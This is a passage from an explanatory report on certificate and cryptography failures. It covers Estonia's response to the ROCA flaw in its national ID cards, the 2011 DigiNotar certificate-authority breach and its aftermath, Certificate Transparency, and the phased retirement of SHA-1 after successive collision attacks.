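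Official sources give 750,000, 760,000 and 800,000 affected cards. The figures probably describe the same fleet at different times. Estonia had issued 750,000 of the cards by early September and kept issuing cards with the flaw until 25 October. At the average rate since 2014, about 5,000 a week, those seven weeks would have added some 35,000. The total would then be close to 800,000, which also fits the final count of 494,000 renewed and almost 300,000 revoked. The 760,000 were the cards still unrepaired when the cabinet met, after nearly 40,000 renewals.

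### Repairing a card without replacing it

Estonia could not use CERT/CC's workaround of generating an RSA key elsewhere and loading it onto the chip, because a signature is legally binding only if the card generates its own key and never releases it. Cybernetica, an Estonian security company that worked on the repair, explains in *Solving the Estonian ID-card Case* that the engineers also considered other RSA key lengths. But the chip could not generate 3,072-bit keys, and the engineers had to decide before the researchers published the details of the attack, so they abandoned RSA.

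The chip's sound elliptic-curve code saved the fleet. Cybernetica chose P-384, a curve standardised by NIST, the US standards institute, mainly because operating systems and applications already supported it. Other curves had better security properties but too little support.

Estonia also already had a way to deliver the repair. It had introduced remote updating in March 2016 to correct one wrongly coded bit in older certificates, which a future version of Google Chrome would have rejected. It used the system again in 2017 to replace certificates that relied on SHA-1. For the ROCA repair, the owner put the card in a reader, opened the newest version of the ID software and connected to the update service. The update replaced part of the card's firmware, the card generated new keys, and SK ID Solutions signed certificates for them.

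The system had never served so many cards at once, which Cybernetica calls the system's main weak point. Renewal also started without proper testing because time was short. Many people who rarely used their cards online went to police offices, where they crowded out others who needed the card for work. Valtna-Dvořák's interviewees thought separate messages for different groups would have helped, but in September the state did not know who used the card for what. One interviewee estimated that almost 100,000 holders of affected cards had never used online services and that 150,000 to 200,000 depended on them completely.

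Relying parties also had work to do, because drivers and web applications needed changes. SK ID Solutions' *Updates for ID-card Security Risk in November 2017* warned services that renewed cards could not sign files in an old Estonian format and that encryption to them would not work at first. Many services could cope because mobile-ID, which keeps its keys on a phone's SIM card, had moved to elliptic curves some years earlier. Others told RIA that they could not support the new algorithm by the end of the year, and some institutions had to stop their daily work because their systems did not accept the renewed certificates. A bug in Apple's Safari browser prevented it from using the new keys, and one interviewee recalled that Apple only thanked Estonia for reporting it.

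Cybernetica estimated that replacing every card would have taken at least a year. Engineers would have had to choose a new chip, write and test its application, get it certified and buy the cards before a limited number of police staff could start handing them out. The first software update came out 56 days after the researchers' letter, but this speed depended on a second algorithm that happened to be sound. RIA acknowledged in *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018) that the country would have suffered much more if the chip had contained only one cryptographic library.

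### The argument over waiting

The certificates stayed valid for nine weeks, so anyone who broke a key in that time could have used it. Officials gave several reasons for accepting this risk. According to Postimees' *Criminals could have theoretically made digital clones*, they first estimated that breaking one card would cost €80,000 and breaking all of them €60 billion. Both figures were misleading. The price per card was roughly double the worst-case rental cost that Nemec and colleagues later published, and many times the cost for an attacker with their own machines. The fleet-wide total hardly mattered, since an attacker could do serious damage by breaking a few well-chosen cards.

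According to Vaba Eesti Sõna, an Estonian-language newspaper in New York, the police also argued that one confirmed break would legally oblige them to revoke all 750,000 cards, but that a theoretical finding was not enough. Yet the same article says the law allowed revocation when there was reason to believe that someone *could* use a private key without the owner's consent, and the researchers had arguably given the police such a reason. A confirmed break is also a poor trigger for revocation, because a thief would keep it secret and a prankster could get all the cards revoked by breaking one.

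The best argument for waiting was that the card had no adequate replacement. Some vital services had no other way to identify their users, and one interviewee feared that a patient might die if a doctor could not open their records. Mobile-ID was unaffected, but new users needed a valid identity card to activate it. Suspending all the cards in September would have cut people off for about eight weeks before they could do anything about it.

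The American cryptographer Schneier (2017), in *Security Flaw in Estonian National ID Card*, guessed on the day of the announcement that the problem was worse than politicians were saying. In November the digital-rights group EDRi's *Estonian eID cryptography mess* (2017) accused the authorities of insisting that the cards were completely secure and then backing away from that claim. It also claimed that the authorities had waited a month and a half to tell the public, but they took six days. A follow-up, EDRi's *Estonian eID article* (2017), gives the correct date and points out that in September RIA had told people who did not use their cards online that they need not renew them. These people's keys were just as weak, so an attacker could still impersonate them.

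When the researchers announced the flaw on 16 October, the police responded in RIA's *Study Summary Reveals No New Information Regarding ID Card* (2017) that the findings gave them no reason to suspend or revoke anything. This was too optimistic, since Bernstein and Lange reconstructed the attack from the researchers' announcement in a week.

By 2 November the government judged that the threat had become real. Peterkop told ERR News that the full paper showed the attack was easier than RIA had believed, and that malware to exploit it was available, although nobody knew whether it worked. The government also said that the flaw had attracted international cybercrime networks, and the health minister said there was no other way to protect people's health data.

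The change of course was less abrupt than it looked. RIA had already said in September that it would restrict unrenewed cards once updating began, and everyone involved knew when the paper would come out. Officials mainly changed how they described the danger. Waiting for the update was defensible, but Estonia could probably have blocked some cards much earlier with little disruption. About 120,000 of the suspended cards belonged to children, for example, and many adults never used theirs online. To identify those adults, the state would have had to ask SK ID Solutions for usage records, and officials worried about privacy.

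RIA essentially replied to its critics that services had kept running and that it knew of no abuse. EDRi countered that nobody could be certain there had been no harm, and that if there was none, this was due to luck. EDRi was right that nobody could be certain, since forgeries would have looked genuine.

### Protecting signatures already made

The broken keys also cast doubt on years of signed contracts and official documents. Someone who computed a person's private key in 2018 might try to forge a contract dated 2016. Estonia's system made this difficult by recording when each person signed.

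When someone signs a document, the software checks with SK ID Solutions' server whether the certificate is valid. The server returns a signed response with the date and time, which the software stores with the signature. The company also keeps a log in which each entry depends cryptographically on the earlier ones, and it periodically publishes a hash of the log in the newspaper *Postimees*. Even the company could not add a backdated entry without others being able to detect it. An internet standards document by the Network Working Group describes the general principle that a time-stamp or log entry of this kind proves that a signature existed before the recorded date.

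Cybernetica concludes that the older signatures remained trustworthy because their owners could show they had signed before the flaw became known. This assumes that nobody had exploited the flaw earlier, which Bernstein and Lange doubted. A time-stamp proves only when a signature was made, so someone who had broken a key in 2016 could have obtained a genuine time-stamp for a forgery. Time-stamps therefore limited the damage to signatures made when the key may already have been broken, but they could not show when that period began.

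Mets and Parsovs (2019), in *Time of signing in the Estonian digital signature scheme*, found another weakness. The time-stamp is not part of what the owner signs, so someone can replace it with a newer one. Estonian law treats a signature made while the certificate is suspended as invalid, but a newer time-stamp could make it appear valid if the certificate came back into force. RIA replied in *University of Tartu research* that signatures cannot be backdated and that comparing the altered file with the original would reveal which was which. This covers backdating, the main danger after ROCA, but someone who receives only the altered file has nothing to compare it with.

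### Who knew and who decided

In early 2018 RIA commissioned Tallinn University of Technology (TalTech) to study the response. Its researchers held 32 interviews with 41 experts from the ministries, agencies and companies involved, and Valtna-Dvořák later analysed all of the interviews. They are the best source on how decisions were made, but they have a clear bias. Most interviewees had managed the crisis themselves, and the list of organisations does not include Gemalto or Infineon.

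The interviewees said that Infineon informed its customers in February 2017, though they also mentioned an official notice in May. Some alleged that large customers such as Google were already replacing their cards that month. In June, Infineon's representative in Estonia denied that the fault Austria had just reported had anything to do with Estonian cards. Gemalto's formal notice arrived on 31 August, a day after the researchers' letter. Gemalto maintains that it passed the information on in time, but the Estonian authorities deny this.

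Estonia should have heard about the flaw from its supplier, or from another EU country under the rules for reporting security incidents, but both official channels failed. One interviewee thought that only one person in the state institutions could have understood the vague Austrian report, and that he was busy with other things. The effective warning came through personal contacts between the Czech researchers and RIA.

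Estonia then faced the same problem when it had to warn others. Some officials feared that reporting an "incident" under EU rules would force them to revoke all the cards at once, so they reported a "threat" instead. A legal analysis later found the fear groundless. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, praised the report for its technical detail, but the interviewees said that Spain, Slovakia and Poland, which also had affected chips, did not understand it well.

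Nobody had clear authority to lead, and RIA took charge because it had the most expertise. The police had the legal power to suspend the certificates, and the cabinet endorsed their decision. Officials did not declare an emergency, since as far as they knew nobody had broken a card. They improvised what one of them called a "this-is-not-a-crisis" protocol. The interviewees mostly thought this worked, because Estonia is small and they all knew one another. They doubted that a larger country could do the same.

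Estonia had rehearsed a similar problem. In a 2015 exercise, participants revoked 390,000 faulty certificates on paper, but they considered the scenario unlikely and produced no plan of action. In another exercise in early 2017, officials asked public bodies how much they depended on the card, and only one reported even a mild dependency. When RIA asked again during the crisis what would happen if all the cards stopped working, it found that everyone depended on them.

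### Slovakia, Austria and Spain

Austria was the first country to learn of the flaw. The health-service provider's report of 20 June 2017, which concerned a private-sector card, came 71 days before the researchers' letter to Estonia. Peterkop said that trying to break identity cards had become a kind of national sport in Slovakia after hackers offered a reward for breaking the interior minister's card. Nobody had succeeded by 2 November. Spain revoked certificates in November, before its cardholders could get an update.

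RIA claimed in its 2018 review that only Estonia had built remote updating for its cards, and that it could suspend certificates where other countries revoked them. The review does not date the other countries' decisions, so it can't be used to compare how fast they acted. At the time, a former Estonian president complained in ITPro's *Ex-Estonian president* that other countries were staying silent about the flaw.

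Suspending the certificates stopped attackers as well as revoking them would have, but owners could still update their existing cards from home. In the earlier replacement of SHA-1 certificates, owners who missed the deadline had their certificates revoked and needed a new card. The choice between suspension and revocation made less difference to the old keys, since Estonia never brought them back into use.

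### A second flaw, and what changed

The cards' keys had other problems besides ROCA. In February 2017, six months before the Czech researchers' letter, Arnis Parsovs of the University of Tartu had told RIA about cards with identical public keys. In *Estonian Electronic Identity Card*, Parsovs (2020) reports finding from the public certificate directory that Gemalto had generated some private keys outside the chip and, in several cases, had put the same key on different people's cards, which let them impersonate each other. He also found that a separate manufacturing fault had corrupted some public keys, in one case making it possible to recover the full private key.

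Unlike ROCA, this flaw did not make the keys mathematically weak. The keys were generated outside the chip, so someone could have copied them during manufacture, and no examination of the card could show whether anyone had. RIA did not accept Parsovs's claim without checking it, and confirming the flaw took nearly 18 months, partly because ROCA interrupted the work. Postimees' *New ID-card fault could have been intentional* reported that Cybernetica eventually identified 74,581 such cards, of which about 12,500 were still in use. Their owners had two weeks to replace them. Cybernetica suspected that Gemalto had wanted to save time, since a chip can take minutes to generate a key. Gemalto denied any violation. Estonia sued for €152 million and settled in 2021 for €2.2 million.

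Parsovs and the ROCA researchers both worked from public keys. Estonia closed its directory of these keys in September 2017, which made attacks harder but also blocked the kind of independent checking that had exposed both flaws.

Estonia has since reduced its dependence on a single card. Smart-ID, an app that splits the private key between the user's phone and a server instead of relying on a chip, has had the same legal standing as the card for signatures since November 2018. However, SK ID Solutions runs it too, and the TalTech interviewees had named that company as a single point of failure. Estonia introduced a new generation of identity cards in 2019, under a contract that includes penalties if certificates have to be revoked or the chip malfunctions. RIA's *Estonian eID ecosystem* (2025) now lists a second company, Zetes Estonia, alongside SK ID Solutions.

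## The DigiNotar certificate authority breach (2011)

In the DigiNotar breach, the certificate authority failed while its customers' keys were sound, the reverse of the Estonian case. In the summer of 2011, an intruder got the Dutch company's servers to sign certificates for Google, Facebook, the CIA and dozens of other names. Someone then used one of these certificates to intercept the Google traffic of people in Iran. DigiNotar had noticed the break-in before this attack began, but thought it had dealt with the problem and warned neither the browser makers nor the Dutch government.

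DigiNotar started in 1998 as a joint venture of Dutch notaries, and by 2011 it belonged to the American company Vasco Data Security International. It sold ordinary website certificates under its own brand and "qualified" certificates for legally binding signatures. It also issued certificates within PKIoverheid, the Dutch government's certificate system, which secured services such as vehicle and land registration.

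Most of the chronology comes from Hoogstraaten and colleagues, whose team at Fox-IT copied the disks of 265 of DigiNotar's computers.

| Date in 2011 | Days since DigiNotar noticed | Event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 17 June | −32 | Intruder enters through public web servers |
| 1 July | −18 | Intruder reaches the part of the network with the CA servers |
| 10 July | −9 | First rogue certificate |
| 19 July | 0 | A routine check reveals rogue certificates |
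| 4 August | 16 | Mass interception of Google traffic begins in Iran |
| 28 August | 40 | A Gmail user posts a browser warning on a public forum |
| 29 August | 41 | DigiNotar revokes the Google certificate; the Dutch government learns of the problem |
| 1 September | 44 | DigiNotar's status server starts to accept only known good certificates |
| 3 September | 46 | The Dutch state withdraws its trust and takes over operations |
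| 13 September | 56 | Microsoft's block becomes automatic in the Netherlands |
| 20 September | 63 | A court declares DigiNotar bankrupt |
| 28 September | 71 | Revocation of all qualified and government certificates |
| 1 November | 105 | Revocation of most of the rest |

### Past the locked doors

The CA servers stood in a room that staff could enter only by passing through interlocking doors and then using a hand scan and a PIN, but the intruder reached the servers over the network. The intruder first broke into two public web servers running an outdated version of DotNetNuke, a program for managing websites, with known security holes. A password found on one of them gave the intruder access to a database server in the office network, and the intruder then reached the CA servers. Home-made tools disguised remote-desktop sessions as ordinary secure web traffic, so the intruder could operate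 the CA servers remotely.

In Fox-IT's interim report, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach "Operation Black Tulip"*, Prins (2011) listed the weaknesses that made this possible. All the CA servers belonged to one Windows domain, so a single administrator password gave access to them all, and that password was weak enough to guess by trial and error. The servers his team examined had no antivirus software, which would normally have detected some well-known tools the intruder used.

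DigiNotar kept its signing keys in a hardware security module, a device that signs data on request but never releases its keys unencrypted. The module probably prevented the intruder from stealing the keys. However, it would sign whatever the CA servers sent it as long as an employee had activated the relevant key with a smartcard. Some keys were always active because the servers used them to sign revocation lists automatically. After a week of failed attempts and experiments, the intruder got the first rogue certificate on 10 July.

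Hoogstraaten and colleagues eventually identified 531 rogue certificates in the logs. The certificates covered 53 names, including Skype, Microsoft's update service, the Tor anonymity network and the Israeli and British foreign intelligence services. A message the intruder left in one script included a Persian phrase that investigators had already seen after a break-in that March at another CA, Comodo.

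### Why DigiNotar thought it was over

DigiNotar had an automated daily test that compared the certificates its servers had issued with the orders in its back office. The test had stopped working, and when it ran again on 19 July, it found certificates that no customer had ordered. According to Prins, the company revoked 128 certificates that day, 129 more on 21 July and another 75 on 27 July. It also hired an outside security firm, which reported on 27 July that the intruder had taken over the web servers and two CA servers. The last known traces of the intruder date from 24 July. By the end of the month, staff believed they had repaired the damage.

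The three batches add up to 332, the number of rogue certificates that Fox-IT later recovered from the CA databases. DigiNotar therefore seems to have revoked every rogue certificate in its own records. But the intruder had deleted records, and the logs showed another 199 certificates, including the one the attackers used in Iran. That certificate's serial number survived only in a deleted database file, which Fox-IT recovered. Even if the daily test had been working on 10 July, it might have missed this certificate, because it could only flag certificates that were still in the records.

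The outside firm was not well placed to correct the mistake, because it regularly tested and audited DigiNotar's security and so was partly checking its own work. It found two compromised CA servers, but the intruder had compromised all eight.

DigiNotar also had evidence that the danger was not over. On 28 July it discovered that someone in Iran had been checking the status of a rogue certificate. It must have known that the intruder was interested in Google, because the rogue certificates it had found and revoked included the first one, which was for Google's domains.

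A warning at that point could have prevented a great deal of harm. Once the breach became public, the main browser makers took about a week to block DigiNotar. If they had started on 19 July and worked at the same speed, they would have protected users with updated browsers before mass interception began on 4 August. But a company that reports such a breach risks its whole business, and DigiNotar went bankrupt 23 days after the news came out. An issuer that thinks it has contained a breach therefore has a strong incentive to say nothing, even though it is the party least able to tell whether the breach is contained.

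### The attack, and the browser that noticed

To read someone's Gmail, the attackers had to divert the victim's traffic to their own server and convince the browser that this server belonged to Google. The rogue certificate convinced the browser, and Hoogstraaten and colleagues think the attackers most likely diverted the traffic with DNS cache poisoning. DNS servers translate website names into network addresses and store the answers for a while. An attacker who floods such a server with forged answers can get it to store a false address, which it then gives to everyone who looks up that site until the entry expires. This would explain why the number of victims repeatedly rose and then suddenly fell. The attackers could probably read stored emails, and could use the mailbox to reset the victim's passwords for services such as Facebook and Twitter.

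Most browsers found a valid signature from a trusted CA and displayed the page normally. Chrome also checked the certificate against a list, built into the browser by Google, of the keys allowed to sign certificates for Google's own websites, a method called pinning. DigiNotar's keys were not on the list, so Chrome blocked the page, and an Iranian user asked about the warning on a Google support forum. Fox-IT's final report dates the post to 28 August, although other Dutch accounts put the first report a day earlier.

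Discovery took considerable luck. Pinning protected only Chrome users, and only on the few websites whose keys Google had built into the browser. The intruder had also made certificates for Yahoo's login page and tested one within two hours of creating it. If the attackers had used that certificate instead of the Google one, Chrome would probably have accepted it like every other browser.

The number of victims can be estimated because many browsers check with the CA whether a certificate is still valid. Between 30 July and the evening of 29 August, DigiNotar's status server received such requests about the Google certificate from 298,140 different internet addresses, and each time it answered that the certificate was good. The number of people could be higher or lower, because a household or office may share one address, one person may use several, and old browsers such as Internet Explorer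 6 never made the check. The count was still rising when DigiNotar revoked the certificate.

Fox-IT's detailed figures show that 95% of the requests (634,665 of 665,974) came from Iran, although its summary gives this as the share of addresses. About 6,000 addresses, or 2%, were outside the country. Most of those in a sample belonged to relays and other services that hide a user's location, so many of their users may have been in Iran too. The status server also received between one and 231 requests about each of eight other unknown serial numbers. These requests may have come from tests or smaller attacks, and nobody has identified the certificates.

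### Why every certificate had to go

DigiNotar's CA databases contained about 124,000 certificates, including expired and test ones. The 531 known rogue certificates amount to less than half a percent of that total. In July, DigiNotar had essentially tried to revoke only the rogue certificates and leave those of its honest customers in place.

Nobody could establish how many other fraudulent certificates there were. Hoogstraaten and colleagues found that the CA servers stored their logs on their own disks, where an intruder with administrator rights could edit them. Records had disappeared from the databases. On the server that issued government certificates, someone had switched logging off for eight hours on the night of 2 July. Four of the servers held 236 serial numbers between them that matched no known certificate. The intruder could also have backed up the databases and logs, issued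 certificates, and then restored the backup, which would have erased all evidence of those certificates.

A clean log was therefore no evidence that a server was safe, although suspicious entries were some evidence of abuse. The security module might have provided independent evidence, but it kept its logs only briefly and lost them whenever someone turned it off. DigiNotar also had no written record of when employees inserted the smartcards that activated the keys.

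A certificate's issue date could not show that it was genuine either, because a forgery might copy a real certificate's serial number and dates. A certificate apparently issued in 2010 could have been made in July 2011. Fox-IT concluded that the intruder could have abused every CA key that DigiNotar managed except the one for the CCV authority, which issued certificates for card payments in shops. The intruder had taken over CCV's server like the others, but could not have signed anything without an active key, and CCV's smartcard had reportedly been in a vault the whole time. DigiNotar's account of where it kept the card was therefore better evidence than all the logs on that server.

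Investigators never found a rogue government certificate, but the Dutch government stopped trusting DigiNotar's government certificates because it could not rule one out. Six years later, by contrast, Estonia's police treated the lack of a confirmed break as a reason to leave the certificates on national ID cards in force.

### From a list of bad certificates to a list of good ones

DigiNotar's status server reported every certificate as good unless the company had revoked it, so it gave the same answer for a certificate that the company had no record of issuing. The internet standard of the time prescribed this behaviour.

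A revocation list cannot protect against certificates that nobody knows about. DigiNotar's software could not find the rogue Google certificate, so staff had to create another with the same serial number and revoke that. They could do this only because the Gmail user had posted the certificate's contents. For 198 other rogue certificates, Fox-IT had log entries with names but no serial numbers, so it could not revoke them one by one.

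On Fox-IT's advice, DigiNotar reversed the rule on 1 September. From then on, the server reported a serial number as revoked if it was missing from the company's back-office records. This blocked rogue certificates that no one had found yet.

The new rule could not catch a forgery that reused a genuine serial number, and it depended on back-office records in a network that the intruder had also entered. It also did not protect people whose browsers never requested a certificate's status, or whose attackers blocked the response. The browser makers still had to remove DigiNotar from their software.

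### Keeping the country running

Removing DigiNotar quickly was clearly right for users in Iran, but it was risky for the Netherlands. Much of the country's official data traffic ran between servers that checked DigiNotar certificates automatically, and a server usually refuses the connection when a check fails, whereas a person can ignore a browser warning.

The Dutch government at first believed it could keep its own certificates out of the problem. The justice inspectorate's review of the crisis response (Inspectie Veiligheid en Justitie, *Evaluatie van de rijkscrisisorganisatie tijdens de DigiNotar-crisis*) describes how Govcert, the government's computer emergency team, heard of the rogue certificate from its German counterpart on 29 August. The next morning DigiNotar told Govcert that the breach affected only its own-brand certificates. On 31 August an official said publicly that DigiD,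 the login for Dutch public services, was safe because the master key was in a vault, not at DigiNotar. A member of the lower house quoted this scornfully in a debate (Tweede Kamer, 2011). The official may have been right about the master key, but DigiNotar ran a subordinate authority under the state's root, and browsers would trust any certificate that authority signed.

The same week, the government asked Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, to exempt these certificates from its block on DigiNotar, and Mozilla agreed. On the afternoon of Friday 2 September, Fox-IT told officials that it could not rule out rogue government certificates. The government withdrew its assurance, and Mozilla dropped the exemption. Ministers met at nine that evening, and at about one in the morning the interior minister announced that the state no longer trusted DigiNotar.

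He also announced that the state had taken over DigiNotar's operations. According to the Inspectie Veiligheid en Justitie, officials wanted to keep the company's administration running while customers moved to other CAs. They also feared that browser makers would otherwise reject all certificates under the state's root, including those from other suppliers.

The legal basis for the takeover was doubtful. The telecoms regulator, OPTA, could remove DigiNotar from the register of companies that issue qualified certificates, and did so on 14 September, but that power did not allow the state to run the company. The government instead relied on the consent of Vasco's board, which it obtained in a conference call on Friday night. It took control at ten the next morning, while its lawyers were still arranging the power of attorney. If Vasco had refused, ministers would have had to find another legal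 ground over a weekend.

OPTA's decision later went to court. The Rotterdam district court (Rechtbank Rotterdam, 2013) recorded that OPTA had relied on Fox-IT's investigation and that the claimant did not dispute Fox-IT's expertise. The regulator and the ministers both depended on the findings of this one private company, which DigiNotar had originally hired.

Microsoft then planned to block all DigiNotar certificates through an automatic Windows update on Tuesday 6 September. Dutch officials thought this could interrupt payments, tax filings, court documents and police systems, and they spent Sunday asking for a delay. They would lose credibility if they called the certificates safe and Microsoft blocked them, but calling the certificates unsafe might itself cause the disruption. Microsoft was reluctant, partly because it did not want to protect its users later than its competitors did.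 On Monday morning it agreed to make the update optional in the Netherlands for one week.

The delay was a reasonable compromise, since the known victims were in Iran, where it did not apply. But Dutch users who did not install the update remained exposed for another week, and nobody could rule out that the intruder had certificates to use against them.

Officials decided not to prioritise replacements centrally, because they expected central priorities to create a huge bureaucracy and arguments over who should go first. Organisations arranged their own new certificates, and the other CAs served them in order of application. Lawyers had about 13,000 certificates to replace. The government and the association of municipalities formed seven specialist teams to help municipalities that were struggling badly. On 12 September, the day before the automatic update, about 29% of municipalities, mostly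 smaller ones, were still not ready. The update nevertheless caused only minor problems, partly because the Tax Administration and some other organisations blocked it on their own computers to gain time.

When DigiNotar's remaining public certificates lost their validity on 1 November, those for tax traffic stayed in force, along with two private authorities. The tax certificates remained in use because replacing them in time was too difficult, whereas CCV's had escaped distrust because there was some reason to think they were safe. Hoogstraaten and colleagues note that the Tax Administration had taken extra security measures and accepted the remaining risk, which it considered minimal. Investigators were also unable to examine two computers because the tax service could not do without them.

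The Inspectie Veiligheid en Justitie judged the crisis response effective and praised its speed. This verdict covers only how central government organised itself and relies partly on interviews with the people in charge. The review also shows that officials improvised, because the official advisory team did not understand certificates well enough to write the scenarios ministers needed. An informal group of four senior officials, which appeared in no crisis plan, did most of the work instead.

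### What the Dutch Safety Board found

According to its *Investigation Diginotar*, the Dutch Safety Board, an independent body that investigates accidents and disasters, studied how public bodies managed the security of their digital communication with citizens before the crisis. The board's report of 28 June 2012 found that these bodies could not always guarantee that security, according to the trade magazine Computable. It put much of the blame on senior administrators. These administrators were responsible for digital security but often knew too little about it to give direction, so the subject rarely came up at their meetings.

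The crisis supports this finding. On 1 September, three days after the first alert, officials were still planning to ask public bodies which DigiNotar certificates they had and what they used them for. Supervision was also weak. *De zaak 'DigiNotar'*, a government audit, found that the criteria for supervising certificate suppliers had been unclear.

The interior ministry's reply, *Reactie op het onderzoeksrapport van de Onderzoeksraad voor de Veiligheid* (Ministerie van BZK, 2012), lists the Dutch Safety Board's recommendations. The board wanted administrators to receive training and to account publicly for digital security. It asked the government to enforce security standards, prepare for incidents, and set up reporting so that an organisation could report an incident once and all the relevant authorities would act on it. For certificates, it called on OPTA and Logius, the agency that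 runs PKIoverheid, to check what suppliers actually did, and on ministers to encourage a culture in which companies report breaches.

The minister accepted most of this but preferred persuasion to new rules for administrators. He set up a two-year task force, arguing that it would change attitudes faster than legislation could. He was firmer with CAs. Logius would commission the annual break-in tests of PKIoverheid suppliers itself, so a supplier could no longer choose its own tester as DigiNotar had. OPTA would visit every supplier at least once a year. The government also promised a law that would oblige vital sectors to report serious incidents. The reporting requirement addressed DigiNotar's silence in July, but it could only help if a company had noticed the breach.

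### Certificate Transparency

Chrome detected the rogue certificate because Google happened to control both the website and the browser. Certificate Transparency gives other website owners a similar chance to spot forgeries by having CAs publish the certificates they issue. Google engineers developed the idea after the DigiNotar breach, and the first technical standard appeared in 2013.

CAs submit each new website certificate to public logs, usually run by other organisations. A log's operator hashes every certificate, then hashes the results together in pairs until one value is left, and signs that value. As with Estonia's signature log, changing an old entry would change the final value, so the change would be detectable. Checking that a certificate is in a log of a billion entries takes only about 30 hashes, and anyone can verify that today's log contains all of yesterday's. The operator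 gives the CA a signed promise to publish the certificate, normally within 24 hours. Chrome and Apple's Safari have required such promises for new certificates since 2018, and the desktop version of Firefox since 2025.

If this system had existed in 2011, browsers would have rejected the Google certificate unless it came with these promises. With them, the certificate would have appeared in public logs by about 11 July, 48 days before the Gmail user's post. The intruder could delete records from DigiNotar's servers but would have had no access to logs kept elsewhere.

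Certificate Transparency now covers nearly all public websites, and evidence from the logs has contributed to later removals of certificate authorities (CAs). It does not cover certificates for legal signatures, such as DigiNotar's qualified certificates. Browsers also mostly trust a log's promise to publish a certificate without checking that the certificate appeared there, so someone who controlled both a CA and enough logs could still hide a forgery. Browsers therefore require promises from more than one log. This helped in 2020, when intruders gained access to the signing key of a log run by the large CA DigiCert, and websites could rely on the other logs.

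The bigger weakness is that somebody has to read the logs. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian CA that Microsoft trusted but the other main browser makers did not, issued 12 certificates without permission for 1.1.1.1, the address of a widely used service run by the internet company Cloudflare. Fina later described them as tests. The certificates were in the public logs, but nobody raised the alarm until September 2025, about a year and a half after the first one. Cloudflare runs logs and offers customers alerts about new certificates, but its own alerts had not covered that address.

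## The phased retirement of the SHA-1 hash function (2005–2030)

The hash function SHA-1 failed over more than a decade, whereas DigiNotar collapsed within weeks of the news of its breach. Anyone could follow SHA-1's decline in the research literature. The US National Security Agency designed it, and the standards institute NIST published it in 1995. It became the usual choice for signing website certificates, software and documents. Cryptographers published the first serious attack in 2005. Certificate authorities (CAs) had to stop using SHA-1 for new website certificates at the end of 2015, the main browsers stopped accepting it in 2017, and NIST plans to finish withdrawing it by the end of 2030.

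### How a collision forges a certificate

A hash function is collision-resistant if nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output. Someone who hashes k inputs has about k²/2 pairs to compare. SHA-1's output is 160 bits long, so each pair matches with probability 2^-160, and a match becomes likely at around k = 2^80. Cryptographers call this the birthday bound, since the same arithmetic shows why two people in a fairly small group often share a birthday. An attack that finds a collision with fewer hashes counts as a break.

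Matching one particular existing document is much harder. It takes about 2^160 attempts, and nobody has found a practical shortcut for SHA-1. An attacker therefore can't take a bank's certificate and construct a twin for it. The attacker has to prepare both twins and get a CA to sign one of them:

1. The attacker predicts the serial number and dates that the CA will put in its next certificate.
2. The attacker drafts two certificates, a harmless one for a website the attacker owns and another that would make the attacker a CA. The attacker then computes filler for each draft so that their hashes match. The filler can hide in the public key, which looks random anyway.
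3. The attacker orders the harmless certificate, and the CA signs its hash.
4. The attacker copies the signature onto the other draft, and browsers accept it.

Researchers did this in 2008 with MD5, an older hash function, and obtained a CA certificate that could have vouched for any website (Stevens, Bursztein and colleagues, 2017, *The first collision for full SHA-1*). A CA can make the attack much harder by choosing long random serial numbers, because the attacker has to know the serial number before computing the filler.

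### The falling cost of an attack

SHA-1 cuts a message into 512-bit blocks and mixes each one into a 160-bit internal state in 80 steps. The known attacks use two messages with small differences, planned so that their effects cancel out. The attacker can choose the messages so that roughly the first 16 steps follow this plan. The later steps follow it only by chance, so most of the computation goes into trying one pair after another. In 2005 a team led by Xiaoyun Wang found a way to connect the early steps to a much better plan for the later ones. This reduced the attack to 2^69 computations, about 2,000 times fewer than the birthday bound but still impractical.

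Other researchers then attacked weakened versions with fewer steps. *Finding collisions for SHA-1* (Karpman, 2018) lists collisions for 64 steps in 2006, 70 in 2007 and 75 in 2011. In 2013 Marc Stevens estimated that a collision for all 80 steps would take 2^61 computations.

The next advance was a freestart collision. SHA-1 always begins from a fixed internal state, but in a freestart collision the attacker also chooses the starting state, and can choose a different one for each message. This is easier than finding a full collision but less useful. Real software uses the standard starting state, so the two messages don't collide when it hashes them, and there is no known general way to turn a freestart collision into a full one. *Freestart collision for full SHA-1*, by Stevens, Karpman and Peyrin, presented the first for all 80 steps in October 2015. Finding it took about 2^57.5 computations,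 or ten days on 64 graphics cards.

The result still mattered for two reasons. SHA-1's design came with a proof that the whole function is collision-resistant if the part that processes a single block is, and the result showed that this part is not. The experiment also showed how cheaply graphics cards could do this kind of work. The team estimated that a full collision would cost $75,000 to $120,000 in rented computing time. Schneier had forecast in 2012 that it would cost about $700,000 in 2015 and $173,000 in 2018. He considered the 2018 figure affordable for criminals, and the new estimate was already below it.

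On 15 January 2017 researchers from Google and CWI, a Dutch research institute, found the first full SHA-1 collision. Stevens and colleagues put the work at 2^63.1 computations, which took about 6,500 years of processor time and 100 years of graphics-card time. This exceeds the 2^61 estimated in 2013, partly because the units differ. Leurent and Peyrin, in *SHA-1 is a Shambles*, equate 2^61 computations on ordinary processors with 2^64.7 on a graphics card, although the card does each one far more cheaply.

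The team used the collision to make two PDF files that have the same hash but display different pictures. The files are identical before and after two random-looking blocks, and the differences in those blocks can determine which picture the viewer shows. This kind of collision is much less useful for certificates, where a forger wants different names and powers in the two versions.

A chosen-prefix collision starts from any two different beginnings and adds filler to each so that their hashes match. Leurent and Peyrin published the first one for SHA-1 in 2020, after two months of computing on 900 rented graphics cards. They paid $75,000 and estimated that an efficient repeat would cost $45,000. They made two keys for PGP, the email encryption system, one with a victim's name and one with the attacker's name and photograph. If a third party signed the attacker's key using SHA-1 to vouch for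 it, the attacker could move that signature to the key with the victim's name.

| Date | Attack | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2005 | Theoretical collision attack, 2^69 | |
| March 2006 | | NIST tells federal agencies to stop using SHA-1 for signatures, by the end of 2010 at the latest |
| 2011 | | NIST deprecates SHA-1 for new signatures |
| 2013 | Improved estimate, 2^61 | Microsoft announces end dates |
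| October 2014 | | CA/Browser Forum agrees to end issuance |
| October 2015 | Freestart collision, 2^57.5 | Forum members drop a plan to extend issuance |
| 1 January 2016 | | Ban on new website certificates takes effect |
| January 2017 | Full collision, 2^63.1 | Browsers begin to reject SHA-1 certificates |
| 2020 | Chosen-prefix collision, 2^63.4 | |
| December 2022 | | NIST announces complete withdrawal by 31 December 2030 |

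### From advice to deadlines

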